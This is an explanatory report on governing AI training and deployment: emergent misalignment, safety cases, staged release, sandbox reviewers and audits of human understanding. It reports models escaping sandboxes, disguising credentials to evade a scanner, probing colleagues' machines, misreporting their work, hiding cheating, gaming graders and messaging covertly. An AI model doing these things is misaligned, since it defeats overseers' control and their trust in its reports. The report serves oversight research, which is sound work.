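The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples contained similar insecure code but the user requested it for a computer security class. A launch gate that compared the two datasets would have found nearly identical code. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that such failures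 can arise even if bad examples make up only a small part of the training data.

The amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour might change. Buhl and colleagues' sample model uses 10²⁶ operations in its main training, so an allowance of 10 percent is 10²⁵. Training a model of that size once on 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which is less than 1/200,000 of the allowance. The allowance suits claims about what a model can do, because large gains in ability usually take a lot of training, but not claims about what it tends to do.

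Training length can affect whether a model becomes misaligned, even when the data stay the same. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned, but stopping at step 8 kept them aligned and preserved their performance on the task. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across training runs with different random seeds. Those two were among the largest, so finding no misalignment in small models is weak evidence that larger ones will stay aligned.

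*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depends heavily on details that few people would list on a launch form. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of the apparent cure came from differences in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They take this as a sign that emergent misalignment is more fragile than earlier work implied. That fragility is a problem for anyone approving a range of runs, because a minor change could remove the misalignment or bring it back.

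*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why training on an unrelated task, such as ordinary mathematics problems, can weaken a model's safeguards after early tests look fine. In its theory, a model's safety training depends on a small set of directions among its billions of weights. Training on the unrelated task hardly moves the weights in those directions at first, but continued training can begin to do so. If the theory is right, the lab should test the finished model rather than rely on a checkpoint from the first hour.

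None of these studies measured how often routine tuning makes a model dangerous, and in much of the research the experimenters deliberately chose bad data. Some effects may also be predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before training to partly predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. A lab could use such predictions to choose which tests to run. But *An Emergent Mirage* looked for an internal change that would reliably signal the onset of misalignment and did not find one, so labs can't yet count on a simple alarm.

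Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules for one narrow training task. Among the runs that learned the task well, none was clearly better aligned than the rest. This result comes from a single task, but it suggests that the data and how thoroughly a model learns them matter more for alignment than the schedule does. The researcher's range therefore seems sensible, since it fixes the data, caps the number of steps and lets the learning rate vary. Her penalty deserves more suspicion because it changes what the model is rewarded for.

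Testing a sample from the range gives only limited assurance about the rest. Suppose the lab trains 100 variants with randomly chosen settings before it approves the range, and finds nothing wrong with any of them. It can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of the variants in the range are bad, so the month's 1,000 runs could still include nearly 30 bad ones. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the lab would have to test about 3,000 variants and find nothing wrong, which is three times as many as it wants to run. These figures also assume that the test catches every bad variant and that the month's runs are chosen at random, whereas a search concentrates on the settings that score best.

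Checking only the extremes takes less work, but it gets harder as settings are added. Two settings have four combinations of highest and lowest values, and ten have 1,024. Bad behaviour could also appear only at some middle value, or only with certain seeds. So although approving a range saves reviewers from reading 1,000 requests, the researcher's case still tests every trained model within it for openness about cheating.

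### OpenAI's rules for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply safety cases to frontier reinforcement learning runs, which are far larger and rarer than the invented lab's experiments. Even one such run needs a case that covers many models, because the weights keep changing throughout training. Under the guidelines, the documents required before a run starts or continues should cover how the developers keep training from producing bad behaviour, how they contain the model, and how they monitor it.

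Another team member then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to respond. Next, the case goes to senior leaders, including a head of research or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run, a power that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group doesn't have.

Suppose a case has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers has an even chance of noticing it. If they judge independently, at least one will veto the run 87.5 percent of the time, whereas a majority vote would stop it only half the time. But the reviewers all read the same document, so they will tend to miss the same things. The dissenting report may be the most valuable part of the process because it gives them something to read that was not written by people who want the run to go ahead.

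The incentives are less clear. Leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews, as 卜 reports. That gives them a reason to take the case seriously. But a head of research may be responsible for a run and also hold one of the three vetoes over it, and is probably the least likely of the three veto holders to use it.

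Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, should have access to the case, and auditors should be able to check whether it is sound. If someone finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all affected runs has to take effect immediately. This pause is separate from the automatic one that follows an unanswered alert. Reopening a dynamic safety case means that a run may have to stop even if it is behaving perfectly, because the reasons for trusting it have changed.

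In September, OpenAI still regarded full safety cases as an aspiration and was working on a framework to make the practices official. It acknowledged that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. By November, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases.

The invented lab could sustain a process this thorough only if each safety case stayed valid for long enough. Suppose a case takes 40 hours of the reviewers' time, including the dissenting report, and each of the ten researchers needs one. That makes 400 hours, and the eight reviewers have about 60 a day between them. Each case would have to last nearly seven working days just for the reviewers to keep up, with no time left for alerts or anything else. If each case lasted 30 days, the work would take up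 about a third of their time. If agents change the grader every afternoon and void the case each time, the reviewers can't keep up.

### Approving changes to medical software in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves ranges of changes to AI software. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device has to apply to the agency again. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to include a *predetermined change control plan* in their original application instead. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

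The agency's guidance on AI software, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan have three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and how updates reach users. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.

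One of the FDA's examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Under a suitable plan, the manufacturer could retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detected real emergencies at least as well. If the retrained software also turned out to predict emergencies 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer could not advertise that ability without going back to the agency, because the plan would not cover it even though it is an improvement.

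The hypothetical lab could copy much of the FDA's approach. The researcher's safety case likewise names the permitted changes, the tests and the pass marks. But a plan to let agents make any change that raises the score would be far too vague for the FDA, which recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The FDA is also independent of the company that wants to make the changes, while the lab would be approving its own range of permitted changes.

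Another advantage of medical software is that the manufacturer can measure the main risk directly on old cases, because doctors can usually establish afterwards whether a patient really was unstable. The lab wants to know whether the model would deceive people when it mattered, but it tests openness about cheating as a substitute.

### Similar models under the EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models agree to assess severe risks and to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider those risks acceptable. The report must include foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold, much like the assumptions in a safety case. The developer must update the report if there are reasonable grounds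 to think the explanation has been seriously undermined.

A developer does not need a new assessment from scratch for every variant. European Commission guidelines from the same month treat a developer's later work on its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle. A different company that modifies the model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training on a few thousand examples of insecure code would fall far below that threshold, as it would below the allowance in Buhl and colleagues' sample case.

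The code also has a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The developer must know the reference model well, but the new model does not have to descend from it. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause severe harm, and know of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. If these conditions are met, the developer can skip the outside evaluation that the code would otherwise require for that risk, and the report updates otherwise due every six months for its most capable models.

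This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but it is better at catching new abilities than new habits. A variant that has learned to hide its cheating could pass the benchmarks if it is no better at hacking than the reference model. The rule about known differences would exclude it only if the developer had tested for that habit or had some other reason to suspect it.

Most experimental variants would not reach that stage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is also the company's public summary for the code, applies its risk process to covered models the company has deployed externally. It includes internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight. A variant that the invented lab trains at noon and deletes by evening would probably never come under the framework, whatever it did in between.

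## When may a variant leave the research environment?

Most of the invented lab's variants never leave the research environment. Its ten searches a day produce ten winners from 1,000 runs, and most winners only help a researcher decide what to try next. Suppose the lab releases one variant a week to its own staff and one every two months to the public. The eight reviewers have about 300 working hours a week. If they spend 100 hours on the variant staff are about to use, they still have about 200 for alerts, new ideas and everything else.

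Staged deployment is workable at high volume because reviewers examine a variant most closely just before it gains new users, new tools or more influence over other work, and the lab discards nearly all variants before that point. But the lab has to be able to contain each variant until then, and has to notice when one gains influence.

### From research to staff to the public

OpenAI relies on different protections at each of its three stages. During research it depends mainly on sealed environments and monitors, because it does not think it can yet count on a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm, as 日本時事新聞 reports. Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out of these environments, so that staff can find the weak points first. Staff who use a model in their daily work need it to reach real systems, so at that stage OpenAI depends more on the model's behaviour,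 on filters and on monitors. Before each move it checks the following:

| Move | What changes | What OpenAI checks or adds first |
|---|---|---|
| Research to staff use | The model leaves the sealed environment | Whether it gets around security restrictions, how it behaves in replays of past coding sessions, and how easy it is to monitor; filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, set up as for the public |
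| Staff use to release | Many more users, some of whom want to cause harm | More tests of behaviour and safety, automated attacks on the safeguards, outside testing for the most capable models, and a review of the alerts from staff use |

The last item treats use by staff as a test in its own right. The public release is also staged, since OpenAI gives some of its strongest cybersecurity and biology capabilities only to vetted experts.

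OpenAI generally requires staff who use Codex, its coding agent, to work with a tool called Auto-review. Codex can act freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer, and a second agent judges any action that would go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 720 would leave the sandbox. Auto-review approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to carry on after four of the refusals, and asks the user about the other three.

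A person therefore answers three questions instead of 720. People who have to approve hundreds of dull requests get tired of it, and Trębacz and colleagues report that some switch to a mode with no restrictions at all. Asking three questions that someone reads is probably better oversight than asking 720 that go unread. However, the figures don't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused.

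OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Later that month, people at the company decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had wanted to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the model as better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and worse at asking permission before going ahead, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

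This is good evidence that a late gate can stop a valuable model. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for a model's capabilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave. A search that ranks variants by finished tasks could easily favour one that never stops to ask. OpenAI may also have given up less by cancelling the model than a company with one launch a year would have. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before.

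### Trouble before the first gate

A gate before staff use would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the models were still in testing. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" danger level, and extended this requirement to development only for models at the top level, "Critical".

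Safeguards also don't help unless they are switched on. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows at the think tank GovAI, raised this at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Chan as saying that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" for models inside the labs, and reports him saying that these models have not necessarily had much safety testing. Chan thought running models with their cyber safeguards off was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, though he did not name one.

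OpenAI said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said that its Claude models lacked the public versions' monitoring and filters when they hacked three companies during tests.

Labs have a good reason to switch off some safeguards during tests. A lab learns little about how well a model can hack if the model refuses or a filter blocks every attempt. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor, which can watch the model without interfering and would be most useful in this kind of test. A lab could reasonably let researchers disable filters inside a sealed environment but require the monitor to stay on at all times.

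OpenAI's November rules partly address the concern. The company now monitors all output from its frontier models during research and staff use, and it applies the same misuse filters to staff as to the public. Chan also suspected that the tests labs publish "maybe have not been representative" of where they use their models. That is harder to fix, because a published test describes a finished model with its safeguards on, while staff may have used an earlier checkpoint with access to company code. Outsiders will not learn much about this soon. Transluce's assessors are getting access to at least one internal-only model at OpenAI but may not publish results about it, according to the company's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

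### Variants that stay behind

A variant that never leaves the research environment can still affect variants that do. It can write their training examples, grade their answers or write the code that trains them. A lab that reviews variants only when somebody wants to release them will miss this influence.

A developer can cancel a model and still build new ones from its base model, which is what comes out of the first and longest phase of training, before the developer shapes its behaviour. OpenAI plans to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further research, according to Davis (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of the *Journal*'s report. This is probably sensible, since the dishonesty may well have come from later training. If it came from the base model, the next model could inherit it.

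The invented lab can deal with this by treating influence as a kind of promotion. A variant has to pass a review before anyone uses it to grade other models, write training data or change shared code, even if it stays on the same sealed machines. The lab also needs *records of descent*, which list the model that produced each set of starting weights, batch of training data, score and piece of code. With these records, staff can trace the effects of a bad variant and undo at least some of them.

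Suppose that on Monday morning an agent starts using one of the lab's variants to grade answers to coding problems, because it is cheaper than the usual grader. On Friday evening a reviewer discovers that it gives full marks to programs that simply print whatever the tests expect. By then 50 later runs have used it. Another 20 runs have built on the results. The records list all of them:

| How the fault reached a run | Runs | Remedy |
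|---|---|---|
| The grader scored the finished variant | 30 | Score the saved answers again with a repaired grader |
| The grader's scores trained the variant | 20 | Withdraw the variant and retrain it with a repaired grader |
| The run started from the weights of one of those 20 variants | 12 | Withdraw the variant and repeat the run from clean weights |
| The run used training examples written by one of those 20 variants | 8 | Delete the examples and retrain without them |

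Records reduce the number of runs the lab has to deal with from all 5,000 of the week's runs to 70. In 30 of these, the weights are fine and only the scores are wrong, though a wrong score may have led a search to discard its best variant. The variants from the other 40 may have learned to cheat. If all runs are about the same size, repeating these 40 takes 4 percent of one day's computing, but the lab would repeat only the few that somebody still needs.

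Some of the 40 may have learned nothing bad, because they rarely saw a problem where they could cheat. To find out, the lab can retrain one variant with the repaired grader, keep everything else the same, and compare how often the two versions cheat. 卜 reports that OpenAI, in its September guidelines, asks researchers investigating serious misbehaviour to run experiments of this kind, removing one part of training to see what changes.

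The lab has to keep the records, including the graded answers, after it deletes the variants. These records take little storage. If each run produces 10,000 answers of about 8 kilobytes each, 1,000 runs a day produce 80 gigabytes of answers daily, which fits easily on an ordinary disk.

Records of descent are much weaker if information moves between runs in unplanned ways. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents left each other messages in files on an internal service that stored software packages, although the company had meant to keep them apart. Gioino reports that they had been doing this for months. A log of which run officially used which model's output would have shown no connection between the agents.

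### A model that would not give up

In July 2026, OpenAI described failures that its tests had missed in a long-running model. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and OpenAI had let staff use it only in a limited, monitored way.

Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. This model often kept looking for a way out. In one internal test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better way to lower the learning rate during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its work.

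In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When an automated scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI concluded that it could no longer judge such a model one action at a time, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. This is a problem for tools like Auto-review, which assess each action separately. A model that works for days also has time to learn what such a tool misses.

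The company paused staff access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It found that the model got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. It also made sessions easier for users to inspect and added a monitor of whole sessions that can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This last step has a weakness, because the user making that decision is also waiting for the work.

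OpenAI tested the new safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. On 20 July it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

"Low severity" slightly understates what happened. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, and failed. In another, it issued a command to shut down every program it had permission to stop on its machine, which happened to time out. These attempts did little damage, but a lab that wants to learn how a model behaves should judge their severity by what the model tried to do.

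### What limited use and replays can teach

The case supports starting with a small group of users, because OpenAI could pause access before many people depended on the model. But limiting the number of users did nothing to contain the GitHub post, which reached the public internet from an internal test, not from staff use.

Limited use is also slow to reveal rare failures, especially for models that work on long tasks. Suppose 20 people at the invented lab each give a new model one day-long task every working day. After three weeks they have watched 300 sessions. If nothing serious has gone wrong, the lab can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of such sessions go seriously wrong. If it then releases the model to 10,000 people who use it in the same way, it could still see up to about 100 serious failures a day. A chatbot that answers in seconds would give the same 20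 people thousands of observations in a week.

A replay is faster because it starts from situations in which the model is known to misbehave, but it includes only failures that somebody has already noticed. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may also behave differently the second time, both by chance and because engineers can't rebuild the original situation perfectly. If the model behaves well in a replay, that replay doesn't test whether the monitor can catch misbehavior.

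The number of cases also matters, and OpenAI does not report it. Suppose the invented lab replays 20 failures and its monitor catches all of them. The true miss rate on failures like these could still be as high as 14 percent. If engineers designed the monitor using the same 20 cases, the result is even weaker evidence, for the same reason that a winning variant's score on the test used to select it is too high. The lab could set aside five of the cases as a held-out test, although five is very few. Replaying only bad sessions also does not show how often the monitor would interrupt good ones. OpenAI made its first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less.

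### What nobody can take back

Ordinary software companies have released products in stages for years. They typically give a new version to perhaps 1 percent of users, compare its crashes and errors with the old version's, and then extend it to more people in steps. If something goes wrong, they *roll back*, returning everyone to the old version, often within minutes. This works well because most serious faults quickly show up as errors and the old version remains available. It can still go wrong, as it did at Knight Capital.

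An AI developer can roll back a model in the same way, by sending users' requests to the previous one. Restoring old weights is easy, but it does not recall an email that an agent has sent or delete data that it has copied to another company's server. If the developer has published the weights, other people will keep their copies. Outsiders may also have trained their own models on the model's answers.

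An idea is just as hard to recall once others have seen it. OpenAI quickly closed its model's submission to the NanoGPT speedrun, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. When another company, Prime Intellect, was testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same contest, Claude found the submission, used the discovery and credited it. The discovery was a harmless improvement to a training method, and anyone can trace its spread because the participants gave credit. They would be much less likely to credit a method of getting past a monitor.

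Inside the company, the hardest thing to undo may be the work a model did while staff trusted it. Suppose the invented lab lets a new model write code for 20 working days, at 200 changes a day, and then withdraws it for dishonesty. The lab restores the old model within minutes, but the new model's 4,000 changes remain in the shared code. At 40 reviews a day, reviewers would need 100 working days to check them all. Deleting them all is hardly better, since other people's work now depends on many of them. Records of descent would let the reviewers start with the changes to monitors, graders and access controls. There might be 100 of these, which would take two and a half days to check if the reviewers can still understand the code.

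## Do the people who approve the work still understand it?

Reviewers at the invented lab can check a withdrawn model's changes only if they still understand the code around them. At real developers, some staff say they are losing track of their work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who writes that he barely looks at raw code himself, and that researchers are becoming less able and less willing to treat work driven by models as truly their own. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two people's remarks are weak evidence of how common this is, but both could still approve a run, so a count of approvals would not reveal the problem.

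### What the gap consists of

Chan and colleagues count only informed control as oversight, so an approval by someone who doesn't understand the research doesn't narrow the oversight gap. They also separate *oversight capacity* (expertise, staff time and monitoring tools) from the oversight people actually achieve, because a company can have capable reviewers and not use them.

Suppose 60 requests a day at the hypothetical lab need a proper review. The reviewers have time for 40, and they understand 25 of the 40 they approve. That leaves 35 requests that no reviewer has understood. Hiring more reviewers could cover the 20 that nobody had time for, but the other 15 don't appear in any backlog because they have already been approved.

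Automation can push each quantity in either direction:

| | How automation can narrow the gap | How automation can widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight needed | Capable models may make fewer mistakes than people | Models may make more mistakes, or cheat; there is more work to check; each decision matters more if progress speeds up |
| Capacity | Agents leave full logs, and a company can monitor them constantly, which employees would not accept; AI tools help reviewers | Results may be harder to follow; staff lose detailed knowledge of the code; the company may employ fewer researchers |
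| Oversight achieved | Researchers have more time for review | Staff give agents instructions and don't watch what they do; hurry makes people careless |

Most entries in the middle column depend on a company choosing to spend time or money on oversight, whereas people lose their knowledge of a codebase simply by not working in it. So the gap will probably widen unless somebody works to close it.

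### Three ways to measure it

Three of the 14 measures that Chan and colleagues propose are particularly useful here. One is a survey about AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run. The people who approve the decision report whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged, and what oversight the system had. The survey could be part of the approval form, so it takes little extra work, but staff who worry about their reputation may understate how much they relied on AI.

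Another measure is how researchers spend their time. Software, probably using an AI model, would classify the activity on each researcher's screen, such as writing code, analysing results, directing agents or reviewing the agents' output. If output doubled while reviewing time fell, that would be a clear warning. However, the measure would count an hour of tired skimming the same as an hour of careful reading, and employees may reasonably object to the software.

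The most informative measure is an *oversight effectiveness retrospective*. The company takes a random sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes, experiment analyses and logs from monitoring training runs. It records who reviewed each item and how much AI helped with the review. It then tracks any defects found, how serious they are, and whether people found them during review, after review but before the work was used, or once it was in use. This shows what share of the work had defects that review missed and how long those defects went unnoticed.

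These figures are easy to misread. Suppose the invented lab finds half of the defects its reviewers miss within 60 days, at a steady rate. It will then have found half of the missed defects in changes from 60 days ago, but only about 8 percent of those in changes from last week. A manager who compared the two would think review had become six times better, so the lab should compare changes at the same age. The lab probably also gives its riskiest changes to its most careful reviewers, in which case the changes they review could show more defects than changes nobody read. And if a new grader makes a model slightly harder to monitor, the lab may never count the problem, because nobody will recognise it as a defect.

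Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes any measure of whether staff understand what their agents produce. The companies report how often people step in, but someone can send an agent back to try again just because the output looks wrong, without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest checking the transcripts for signs of understanding, such as how long people inspect the output and whether they question the agent about it. They treat these signs as clues about where to look more closely, because good numbers don't prove that anyone understands the work.

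### What watching does to attention and skill

Factories automated long before AI labs did. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens to operators of industrial plants when their job changes from running a process to monitoring a computer that runs it. They usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill. But skills fade without use, so even an experienced operator may have lost them after years of monitoring. Bainbridge also worried about later operators, who would never have run the plant by hand as the first people to monitor it had.

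Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that a machine has to watch for rare faults and sound an alarm. That leaves the question of who notices when the alarm is broken.

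She also argues that when a computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Reviewers at the invented lab are in the same position when an agent has rewritten a grader four times in one morning. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. An agent that quietly adjusts settings whenever a run becomes unstable could hide a fault from a researcher in the same way.

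Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because operators rarely have to step in. If better monitors and safer methods cut the invented lab's bad runs from ten a day to one a month, each of its eight reviewers would see a real one about every eight months. Bainbridge suggests letting operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The lab could have every reviewer investigate one run a week from the raw records. If each investigation took an hour and a half, the team would spend 12 of its 300 weekly hours on this practice.

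Divided attention weakens monitoring, as boredom does. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental research and found that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners. A researcher who approves agents' work between her own experiments is therefore a worse monitor than her expertise would suggest. Better technology does not seem to have removed these problems. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited Bainbridge's argument in three fields and found that systems had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It also describes a newer irony in cloud computing, where cheap machines can make systems less dependable because developers bypass company procedures.

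### Learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI keeps people from gaining new skills, rather than losing old ones as Bainbridge's operators did. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

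The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). Anthropic, where the study originated, reports average scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, a slightly wider gap. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

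The largest difference was on debugging questions, which matter most for oversight because they test whether someone can find out why code is wrong. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how the group learned.

Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. The four who let it do everything averaged 39 percent, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent, close to the average for the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions.

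This experiment was short and quizzed people straight afterwards, and it does not measure whether experienced engineers forget what they know. It is still relevant to them, because when agents rewrite a codebase every week, even its senior engineers are newcomers to much of it. The experiment also used an old assistant that people had to ask questions. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people can use them with less thought.

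Some evidence suggests that AI does not always erode skill. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do. About 45 percent described doing familiar work faster, and 37 percent described work that had previously been beyond them. Some said they had learned new skills with AI. These are self-reports, and the survey did not test anyone's skills. The 37 percent who could not have done the work before may also be unable to tell when it is wrong, which would make it hard for them to review. Choudhuri makes the similar point that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

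### Reading the summary instead

Lermen estimated that agents may write thousands of times more than people can read, so reviewers will increasingly rely on software to summarise this output. Pal and Mueller (2026) built one such tool, described in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, and tried it on the first 103 papers by FARS, an automated research system. FARS ran for more than 417 hours from 12 February 2026 and wrote over 166 papers, or one every two and a half hours.

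Their tool maps papers by topic, groups the weaknesses that reviewers found, and plots how both change over time. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missed related work, or used too little statistical analysis. Over time, vague descriptions of methods became rarer, but more papers tested an idea on only one task or dataset. The tool can show trends like these, which a person reading the papers one by one could easily miss even with more time.

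The main risk is that a summary leaves out what matters. An AI system wrote both the papers and the reviews, and Pal and Mueller warn that errors in the two may compound. A flaw that the AI reviewer misses does not appear on any chart. The tool also helps people decide which papers to read by plotting each paper's review score against its novelty. It measures novelty by how rare a paper's keywords are, so a keyword that appears in one paper counts as 1 and a keyword that appears in 100 papers counts as 0.01.

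This formula would rate write-ups of the researcher's 100 runs on long reasoning as about as unoriginal as possible, because they would all share the same keywords. If the model in one run had stopped writing down its intention to cheat, and the write-up did not mention it, the tool would give nobody a reason to open that write-up. Pal and Mueller present the tool as a guide to where experts should look, not a replacement for them, and experts have not yet formally evaluated it.

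A lab can at least check its summaries against the full records. If 5 percent of the summaries omit something important, a random sample of 45 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the reviewer who compares the sample with the originals still has to understand the work well enough to recognise the omission.

### Examining the people

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test that understanding directly. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research to find out whether they understand it. The object of the audit is a *contribution*, a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to a training recipe. It may involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.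 The audit goes as follows:

1. The auditors choose a contribution. They can pick an important or unusual one, follow up signs of poor review, or choose at random. They should choose some at random so that the company can track trends.
2. They study the code, plans, results and records without telling the team. They may use AI to learn about the work but must understand it well enough to question people themselves. If the risk is low or the records already show good understanding, they can write a short report and stop there, unless they chose the contribution at random.
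3. They call a meeting at short notice, too soon for the team to make up for not having understood the work. If the team does not meet them in time, the company must treat the contribution as if it had failed until the meeting takes place.
4. The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
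5. The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure.
6. The team can correct the draft report and appeal to a review board. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal, and the board should rely mainly on the original meeting, so that an appeal does not give the team more time to study.

After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses all releases of systems that depend on it, including releases for internal testing. Work resumes when the auditors verify that someone now understands the contribution. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and has to roll back the affected releases.

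The team needs a deep understanding of the design, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions, but only needs to be familiar with the main findings and the analysis. They do not have to explain the model's inner workings or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the industry generally knows. Each important question needs someone in the room who can answer it.

A fictional case in the paper, drafted by Claude and edited by the researchers, shows how this might work. A team has built software that tries many training settings, scores the results and automatically sends the best checkpoint to other teams. Agents wrote about 70 percent of the code. The team lead explains the design well and says that runs that stop early are left out of the ranking. A colleague who is asked to point to the relevant code finds that these runs are included, and that the software replaces any missing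 score with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped before its safety test would therefore get the median safety score. Nobody knows whether such a run has ever ranked first. The team understands the design but not the implementation, even though people reviewed every code change.

In a second invented case, an engineer repeats a test because the first result looks odd, reports only the second, and admits that he can't justify leaving out the first. He passes because he understands what he did, even though it was poor science. Testing understanding separately from the quality of the science gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but it also means that a pass doesn't guarantee the research is sound.

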